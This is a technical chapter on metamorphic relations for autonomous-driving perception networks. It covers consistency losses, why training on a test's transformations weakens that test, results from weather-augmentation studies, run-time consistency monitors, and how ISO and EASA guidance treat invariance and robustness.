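Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For a steering network, the loss for a picture x with the human driver's angle y could be (f(x) − y)². Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training pictures, each with a loss of

(f(T(x)) − S(y))²

T and S are the same as in a metamorphic relation, so the label is unchanged when T adds rain and changes sign when T mirrors the road.

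A consistency loss uses the network's own output in place of the label:

(f(T(x)) − S(f(x)))²

This loss is the metamorphic relation written as a training objective. It is zero exactly when f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), and it grows with the size of the violation. To include a tolerance, a developer can use max(0, |f(T(x)) − S(f(x))| − ε), which is positive for every violation and zero for every pass. A test script and a training program then calculate the same number, and the training program changes the weights to reduce it. The calculation requires no labels, so developers can use any recorded drive.

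A network trained only with a consistency loss could minimise it by always steering straight ahead, which would be useless. Developers therefore add the consistency loss to the ordinary training loss. AugMix, a training method for image classifiers, adds a penalty for differences among the predictions for a picture and two altered copies of it.

Data augmentation has a similar effect without comparing outputs directly. If the predicted angles for a dry frame and its rainy copy are both within 1 degree of the human angle, they are within 2 degrees of each other.

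Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) proposed deliberately using metamorphic relations to choose training data in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced some of the handwritten digits in a training set with transformed copies of others, keeping the total the same. For each of five relations, the network then classified new digits significantly better. However, they reported each relation at a different setting, such as 1,500 training pictures for rotation and 15,000 for shifts, and claimed a benefit only "under certain settings".

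### What a pass shows after training

Suppose that 20% of candidate networks would work in real fog, and that 90% of these and 10% of the others pass a test with artificial fog. Then 18 / (18 + 8) = 69% of the networks that pass would work in real fog, so the test is informative.

Now suppose developers train all the networks on that artificial fog until 90% of the others pass too. The share of passing networks that would cope with real fog falls to 18 / (18 + 72) = 20%, the same as before the test. The training may have helped more networks cope with real fog, but this test can't show whether it did.

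A pass still shows that the training worked for this effect and, if the source pictures are new, that the result carries over to other roads. A failure is more informative than before, because a network that breaks the relation in fog it was trained on has a problem that augmentation didn't fix.

Using one generator for both training and testing can also hide the generator's faults. Suppose it sometimes bends the road to the left while adding snow, and the developer keeps the old steering label. Training then teaches the network to ignore the bend. A test with the same generator also uses the old label as the correct answer, so the network passes. Without that training, the network might have followed the bend and failed the test, and somebody could have investigated the false alarm.

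Earlier image generators that relied only on a map of the original scene's regions sometimes lost lane markings or distorted vehicles. Noguchi (2026), in *AtteConDA*, tries to avoid such faults by also giving the generator the scene's depth and edges.

Wang and Su suggest repeating the cycle of testing and retraining until accuracy stops improving. If every round uses MetaOD, finding no violations at the end would mainly show that retraining had taught the detector to pass MetaOD's tests.

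### DeepTest's retrained network

Tian and colleagues made foggy and rainy versions of the frames in one Udacity recording. They added a random 66% of these pictures to the original training data and retrained Epoch. They then tested it on the other 34% and on the clear originals of those frames. These are the mean squared errors they reported, measured against the human driver's angle:

| Test frames | Before retraining | After retraining |
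|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The random split is a problem because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, and each had a 66% chance of being in the training set. The chance that neither neighbour of a test frame was in the training set is 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%. For the other 88% or so of test frames, the network had trained on a nearly identical picture with the same weather effect and almost the same steering angle.

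The rain result also looks suspicious. After retraining, the error was lower in rain (0.07) than on the clear frames (0.09). If the network had only learned to ignore rain, its error in rain should have dropped only to about the clear-weather level. It may have learned this stretch of road from the foggy and rainy frames. Tian and colleagues don't report a control retrained on clear frames from the same recording, which would have shown how much of the improvement was related to weather.

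The experiment shows that Epoch could learn to handle these two effects without losing accuracy on clear frames. It couldn't show whether the improvement extends to another road, fog generated by another program, or real weather. Holding out a whole recording would have tested whether it extends to another road. Training on fog alone and testing on rain would have shown whether training on one effect helps with the other.

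### MetaOD's retrained detector

Wang and Su split their data differently. They trained a small detector, SSD MobileNet, on 900 street photographs for 200,000 steps and used MetaOD to find 18,707 edited pictures on which it failed. They then continued training for 10,000 steps in three ways and tested each version on 100 ordinary photographs from a separate part of the dataset. The scores are mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

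| Pictures used in the extra training | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 900 photographs | 9.3 |
| The photographs and 900 edited pictures that had caused failures | 10.5 |
| The photographs and 900 edited pictures not checked for failures | 8.6 |

This split avoids DeepTest's problem because the test photographs are unedited and were not used in training. But it measures ordinary accuracy, not whether the detector satisfies the relation. Wang and Su don't report whether pasting a car into a scene still made other cars disappear from the output after retraining, so the number of violations could have fallen, stayed the same or risen when accuracy improved from 9.3 to 10.5.

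The improvement is also uncertain because it comes from one training run per method and only 100 test photographs, and because the other set of edited pictures lowered the score by 0.7 points. Wang and Su suggest that overfitting caused the drop.

The labels they used may be another reason. Each edited picture kept the labels of its original photograph, so the pasted object had no label. A detector trained on such a picture learns to treat a pasted car as background, which could make it miss real cars as well. MetaOD has the type and position of each object it pastes, so it could have added the missing label.

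### From one kind of noise to another

Neither experiment tested a transformation that was new to the network. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested this with photographs of 16 kinds of object. Networks trained on one type of distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise.

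More varied training did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on eight kinds of picture that included only one of two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all the kinds they were trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise they had not seen. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Training does sometimes help with new distortions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, suggest that this can happen when the new distortions resemble those used in training. In one experiment, networks trained on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies also improved on motion blur, which was not in their training data but looks similar to overlaid copies.

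Mintun and colleagues measured such similarities using the features that a trained network extracts from pictures. They compared 512 combinations of basic transformations with 15 test distortions. For 12 of the 15, error was clearly lower when training included something close to the distortion (rank correlation above 0.6). Even a small share of similar training pictures was enough to lower the error.

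They then looked for distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C, a widely used test that damages ImageNet pictures in 15 ways. They chose ten that were about equally hard for a network with ordinary training, which got 58.1% of the old test wrong and 57.7% of the new one. This is how far each augmentation method reduced those errors, in percentage points:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Ten dissimilar distortions |
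|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new distortions, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lost most of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so it is unlikely that the new test was just harder.

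There is also evidence that artificial distortions can prepare a network for real ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. This fits the idea that similarity matters, since artificial blur is fairly close to real blur, whereas weather is harder to copy.

Augmentation did little to protect lidar detectors against a broad set of distortions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* that 25 kinds of distortion reduced the accuracy of eight detectors by 11% on average. With augmentation and noise removal, the drop was still over 10%.

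These experiments used networks trained on limited, known sets of images. Many current models learn from huge collections from the web, which already contain blurred and compressed images. Li and colleagues point out in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C distortions are therefore no longer new to such models. A high score may reflect general robustness or just previous exposure, and a tester often can't tell which.

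### From artificial weather to real weather

Several older studies found that training on artificial weather helped in real weather. According to a review by Ruck and colleagues, artificial fog improved the labelling of real foggy scenes, and artificial rain improved detection in real rain. Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

*FlyAwareV2* (2025) trained networks to label the regions in simulated drone pictures and tested them on real ones. Training in simulated fog instead of simulated clear weather raised the score on real fog from 12.9 to 19.7 out of 100, but lowered the score on real daytime pictures from 48.7 to 28.6. The scores for rain and night also fell.

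Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, kept the clear pictures and added artificial weather to them. They compared simple edits, such as drawn raindrops, with a mixture that also included pictures from a simulator and image generators. The tests used real photographs from ACDC, and the scores measure how well the labelled regions overlap with the correct ones:

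| Added to the clear photographs | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| Simple edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 78.2 |
| Mixture of artificial weather | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 81.7 |
| Real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

For night, the mixture achieved about 60% of the improvement that real photographs gave. For snow it achieved 16%, for rain 9% and for fog nothing. Its largest gain was in clear weather, so its better overall score is poor evidence of robustness to bad weather. The more elaborate pictures also did no better than the simple edits in the four bad conditions. (Real photographs have a further advantage here because they add new scenes as well as weather.)

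Shapiro and colleagues also trained object detectors, each on clear photographs and real photographs of one type of bad weather. On real fog, the detector trained with fog scored 44.6, while the one trained with rain scored 51.1 and the one trained with snow scored 51.4. So training on the type of weather used for testing is not always best, even with real photographs. The foggy photographs contain fewer difficult objects, which may have made them less useful for training.

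Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, give the clearest example of a network that passes the artificial test without improving on the real one. Their program, Clear2Fog, uses the optical formula for fog with estimated distances. They trained detectors on about 270,000 pictures from Waymo's driving data, either clear or with artificial fog, and tested them on new scenes and on 1,140 photographs of real fog. The scores are mean average precision from 0 to 100:

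| Training pictures | Clear | Artificial fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33.5 | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Fog, 150 m visibility | 29.3 | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Fog, 50 to 300 m visibility | 30.8 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Training on artificial fog raised the score by more than five points in artificial fog but slightly lowered it in real fog. The artificial test used different scenes from the training data, which makes the split fairer than DeepTest's, but the result was still misleading about performance in real fog.

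All the scores in the last column are very low, partly because the real photographs come from another dataset recorded in a different region. Those differences could hide a benefit from fog training. Training on about 800 of the real foggy photographs raised the score on the held-out ones to 25.5, but this taught the detector about the new region as well as about fog.

Mohamed and Huang also trained the network on artificial fog before training it on the real photographs. At the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, this lowered the score to between 23.6 and 24.9. At ten times that rate, the scores were 25.7 to 26.7, slightly better than with real photographs alone. But they compared the learning rates on the test photographs, and the figure for real photographs alone is from the usual rate. Some of the small gain may come from the choice of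 rate and not from the fog.

As of late 2026, artificial weather can be worth adding to training data, but neither its realism nor a model's good score on the same kind of artificial weather predicts how much it will help in real driving.

### When training for the test is legitimate

A developer could object that training is how networks come to meet their requirements. If the requirement is that the steering angle must stay within 1 degree when the picture becomes up to 20% brighter, training on brighter pictures is as acceptable as a programmer reading the specification before writing the program.

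This argument is right when the test uses the transformation that the requirement is about. Requirements can cover changes in brightness, mirroring and the removal of a few lidar points. The tester then has to either prove the relation over the whole permitted range or test across that range with new source pictures and transformation strengths that were not in the training data. Some proofs, including the one by Yang and colleagues for steering angles under rotation, depend on such training and are still valid.

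The argument fails when the transformation is a proxy for something else. A carmaker needs a car that can cope with rain, not with a Photoshop filter, so the filter is a useful test only if passing it is evidence that the car can cope with rain. A system trained on the filter may pass the test without being able to do so.

Even then, training on the artificial rain may be sensible. If it makes the car safer, leaving it out to keep the test informative would be a mistake. But the developer can't then use the same rain as evidence that the car is ready for real rain.

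### Keeping some tests out of training

Mintun and colleagues suggest dividing transformations the way researchers normally divide data, with some for training, some for choosing between designs and some for the final test. Transformations in different groups have to look different, not just have different names. Their similarity measure can help with this, but it predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness.

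The drawback is that the network can't learn from the transformations set aside for testing. There are only a few main kinds of bad weather, and few developers would want to release a car whose network had never trained on snow. They could instead train one copy of the network without snow, test it on snow, and then train the final version on everything. The test would show how well the training method prepares a network for unfamiliar weather, but not how the final network behaves. This approach also requires an extra training run for each effect held out.

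An easier option is to test with a different generator from the one used in training. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) describes a program that adds reflections and puddles to the road before it adds fog and streaks of rain. Two older programs in the paper's comparison leave out the puddles and reflections. These would therefore be new to a network trained on the older programs' rain, which might mistake a reflected headlight for another car. In a survey of 77 people, about 61% of the realism ratings for the new program's pictures were 4 or 5 out of 5, but someone still has to check that the program preserves the labels.

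Two generators can also share the same weakness. Clear2Fog and an older program, Multifog KITTI, both use the standard optical formula for fog. People preferred Clear2Fog's pictures in 93% of comparisons, yet training on fog from either program failed to improve detection in real fog. If a network were trained on one and tested on the other, the colours and distances would differ, but the basic model of fog would be the same.

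Real photographs of one place in good and bad weather avoid this problem, as long as they stay out of the training data. They are scarce, so developers will be tempted to use them for both training and testing. Those who do should at least divide the photographs by place rather than by frame. Mohamed and Huang split their foggy photographs by scene, which prevents the kind of overlap that DeepTest had.

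A tester can also keep the same weather transformation and test a different relation. If developers have trained a network to give the same steering angle in fog as in clear air, the tester can mirror the foggy picture and require the opposite angle, or compare successive foggy frames after correcting for the car's movement. A network that learned to satisfy the trained relation by always turning slightly left would fail the mirror test. These tests need no new generator, but each relation needs its own justification, and the tests still do not show whether the generated fog resembles real fog.

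## Relations at run time and in safety standards

A car on the road has no labels to compare its outputs with, but it can still check a metamorphic relation. A monitor transforms the current frame, runs the network again and raises an alarm if the two outputs violate the relation by more than a threshold.

Tests usually start from a clear frame and add the fog. On the road the fog is already in the picture, and no clear version exists. A monitor therefore makes small changes to whatever the camera delivers. It relies on the assumption that a network's output survives such changes in conditions the network has learned to handle, and varies more in other conditions. Suppose a steering network gives these angles for two frames, one clear and one foggy:

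| Version of the frame | Clear | Foggy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0° | 3.0° |
| Slightly darker | 2.9° | 1.1° |
| Slightly blurred | 3.2° | 4.6° |
| Higher contrast | 3.1° | 5.4° |
| Mirrored, with the sign changed back | 3.1° | −0.8° |
| Largest difference from the unchanged frame | 0.2° | 3.8° |

The network steers by 3 degrees in both cases, so its output alone gives no warning. With a threshold of 1 degree, the monitor raises an alarm only in the fog. The alarm shows that the steering angle depends on details that shouldn't matter, though 3 degrees may still be correct.

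### What MarMot detected

*MarMot*, developed at Mondragon University in Spain, treats such disagreement as a measure of the driving system's uncertainty. Four of its five relations require the output to survive a small change to the picture, and the fifth mirrors it. The researchers tried the monitor on a small physical vehicle and on a simulated one. They looked for external anomalies, such as fog, and internal ones, such as a network trained on wrongly labelled data. The best detection rates were:

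| | Physical vehicle | Simulated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| External anomalies | 65% | 54% |
| Internal anomalies | 100% | 88% |

Even at its best, the monitor missed about a third of the external anomalies on the physical vehicle and nearly half in the simulator. The internal faults may have been easier to find because contradictory labels make a network's outputs unstable. A network trained on labels that were all wrong in the same way could be stable, so the 100% applies only to the kinds of fault the researchers introduced.

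*MarMot* did as well as or better than three other kinds of monitor. SelfOracle measures how unfamiliar a picture is by how badly another network reconstructs it. An ensemble compares several separately trained networks. MC Dropout runs one network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Ensembles and MC Dropout also measure disagreement, but they vary the network instead of the picture. A monitor based on relations needs neither a second network nor access to the internals of the one it monitors, so a carmaker could use it on a supplier's component.

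### False alarms and computing time

A monitor's usefulness depends on its false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 minutes of driving contain a dangerous anomaly, and a monitor detects 65% of those but also raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary minutes. It gives 6 or 7 justified alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 12% of its alarms are justified. A threshold set on one circuit, as MarMot's was, may give even more false alarms on a road that looks different.

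Not every anomaly needs a response. In an experiment, an alarm about light fog counts as a successful detection, but passengers would find it a nuisance if the car was steering well.

Checking each relation requires an extra run of the network, so with five relations the network processes six pictures per frame. At 20 frames per second, each frame allows 50 milliseconds. If one run takes 8 milliseconds, six in a row take 48, which leaves almost no time for anything else. Processing the six pictures together on a graphics processor would be faster. The monitor could also check one relation per frame, in turn. It would then need only two runs per frame, but it would check each relation only once every quarter of a second, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 2.5 metres.

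For a network with a memory, the monitor has to mirror the whole sequence of frames and keep a separate memory for the mirrored version. Chauffeur, for example, uses 100 frames, and if the monitor mirrored only the newest one, the road would appear to flip between two frames.

Training a steering model on the transformations its monitor uses weakens the monitor, just as training on a test's transformations weakens the test, because alarms may become rarer without the steering improving. Developers can reserve a few transformations for the monitor and leave them out of training.

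### Objects that flicker

Another check requires less computation because it uses frames that the car already processes. It needs no extra runs of the network, only a program that matches objects between frames. The relation is that detections in successive frames should agree after a correction for movement. If a detector reports a pedestrian in four of five successive frames but not in the middle one, at least one of the five outputs is probably wrong.

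Flicker is a poor guide to how often a detector misses something. If the detector misses an object in a share p of frames, independently each time, two successive frames disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p):

| Share of frames in which the detector misses the object | Successive frames that disagree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

The check therefore responds equally to an object that the detector misses 10% of the time and one that it misses 90% of the time, and it doesn't respond to an object that the detector never detects. In practice, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes flicker even rarer. Flicker also occurs when the detector briefly identifies a reflection as a car, or when a real pedestrian walks behind a post.

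Transforming the current frame avoids the last problem, because nothing in the scene moves between the two runs. It can also reveal an object that the detector has missed in every frame so far, if brightening the picture raises the detector's confidence above the threshold. If the detector misses the object in the altered picture too, neither check raises an alarm. Flicker checks respond to changes that occur on the road, such as a small shift in viewpoint, while a monitor that transforms frames tests only the changes its designer chose.

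### Acting on an alarm

When two outputs disagree, the car can't determine from the disagreement which is right, or whether either is. Sometimes it can still act safely. If only one output contains a pedestrian, the car can respond as if the pedestrian is there. It will then brake for some false detections, which also carries a risk if another car is close behind.

Such a choice is rarely available for steering. If one output steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average leads straight into it. Taking the median of all six outputs removes a single odd answer, but all six come from one network and may share its mistake, so their agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy. A second sensor is more independent. For example, a lidar scan can show whether there is something solid where the two camera outputs disagree.

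Slowing down helps whichever output is wrong, because at half the speed a steering error moves the car a quarter as far sideways. The car can also hand over to a human driver, if one is ready, or stop.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor called FAME that can trigger a move to a safe state when it detects a failure in an AI component. Its designers write the limits on the component's behaviour as formal specifications, and the monitor logs its verdicts so that an auditor can trace each one to a safety goal. A metamorphic relation could be one of those limits. But a safe state can still be dangerous, because a car that stops on a motorway after a false alarm may cause a crash.

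### Metamorphic testing in the standards on software testing

*Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020), a technical report in the international software testing standards, gives guidelines for testing AI-based systems and calls the test oracle problem the main challenge. It includes metamorphic testing among five black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. It defines a metamorphic relation as a description of how a change in the input changes the expected output "(or not)", so invariance is one kind of relation. The report does not require any system to be invariant. It also covers other evidence, such as comparison with a second version of the system, the quality of the test data, and neuron coverage.

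(Readers should be careful with one pair of terms. ISO/IEC defines a false positive as a failure wrongly reported as a pass. In DeepTest and most other research on these tests, a false positive is a false alarm.)

A year later, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), or 29119-4, listed metamorphic testing among its specification-based techniques. In this standard, the relation comes from the required behaviour of the software, whereas in the 2020 report the expected results come from earlier actual results instead of the specification. Both can be true of the same test. The specification doesn't give the steering angle for a foggy frame, so the tester takes it from the clear one, but somebody has first required that fog leave the angle unchanged. The difference matters for requirements because the 2021 wording makes that earlier decision explicit.

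Neither document requires metamorphic testing. An organisation can claim full conformance with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 after choosing just one technique, such as boundary value analysis, which tests values at the edges of a range. A developer could therefore conform fully without checking any metamorphic relations.

ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains how to apply this family of standards to AI. Testers identify a system's risks, then choose techniques to match, along with specialised tests of the data and the model. The introduction refers to 29119-4 for techniques that testers can use on AI, including metamorphic testing. However, the specification lists only the parts on test processes and test documentation as documents whose content counts as a requirement. ISO/IEC still list the 2020 report as published.

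### What the guidance for road vehicles asks for

Car safety standards start from the harm that a system could cause. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts two older standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers functions that rely on sensors and software to interpret the surroundings and that may be inadequate even when nothing has broken. A network that steers badly in fog, without a programming mistake or hardware fault, falls under ISO 21448.

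The introduction and table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 mention neither metamorphic testing nor invariance. According to the introduction, uses of AI in cars vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptable level of risk. ISO instead asks each project for its own assurance argument, which must show with evidence that the AI is safe enough. A developer could use a metamorphic relation in that argument as a safety requirement or as a way to test one, and would have to justify the choice.

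*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving the requirements. One is the definition of the inputs the system must handle, which could specify how thick the fog may get. Another is weaknesses that appear during operation. For example, if a run-time monitor kept raising alarms at tunnel exits, and people confirmed from the recordings that the detector was losing cars there, the developer could write a new relation for sudden changes in brightness.

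Satisfied relations would be only a small part of the evidence. The document has chapters on dataset design and verification, safety analysis, virtual and physical testing, and confidence in the software tools. After release, developers have to collect data from the field and periodically re-evaluate the assurance argument.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. Without such targets, a developer who limits a relation's violations in fog to 1% can't show that this is strict enough, because it isn't known how violations relate to crashes. Experiments by Ul Haq and colleagues, in which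 steering networks passed frame-by-frame tests and then left their lane, suggest that this relationship is hard to establish.

### Stability and robustness in aviation

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, comes closer to treating invariance as something that a developer must demonstrate. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them, and sets numbered objectives for anyone seeking approval. Three of them concern the finished model:

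- IMP-08 asks for its performance on the test data, with the result fed back into the safety assessment.
- IMP-09 asks for proof of stability under the small disturbances expected in operation, such as sensor noise.
- IMP-10 asks for proof of robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for computer vision, and on inputs outside the expected range.

None of the three mentions metamorphic testing, but IMP-09 describes a property that an invariance relation can express. EASA wants the check to cover all conditions in which the system may operate, including rare and extreme cases. IMP-09 gives no tolerance, so the applicant has to propose and defend one. A model that is stable but wrong would fail IMP-08, which is a separate objective.

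Another objective, IMP-06, covers converting a trained network into flight software, which can round its weights or change the order of its calculations. The applicant must list the properties that the conversion should preserve and show that it preserves them. EASA expects this to require methods such as formal proof. The list could include a proven metamorphic relation. Suppose a developer proved that rotating the input by up to 2 degrees never changes the network's output by more than a set amount. The proof would apply to the original weights, and the applicant would have to show that the relation still holds for the rounded ones.

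EASA also ask for monitoring in operation. The system should indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or an estimate of its uncertainty, and it should check that its inputs and outputs stay within their limits. Disagreement between the outputs for transformed frames is one possible estimate of that uncertainty. Recordings must be detailed enough to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during any departure from expected behaviour and, as far as possible, before it. If both the source frame and the follow-up frame are recorded, investigators could later find out which of the two outputs was wrong.

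EASA is still revising this guidance. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a proposed third version of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. This version covers additional techniques, including reinforcement learning. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they verify that a model is robust and performs well enough, and whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions.
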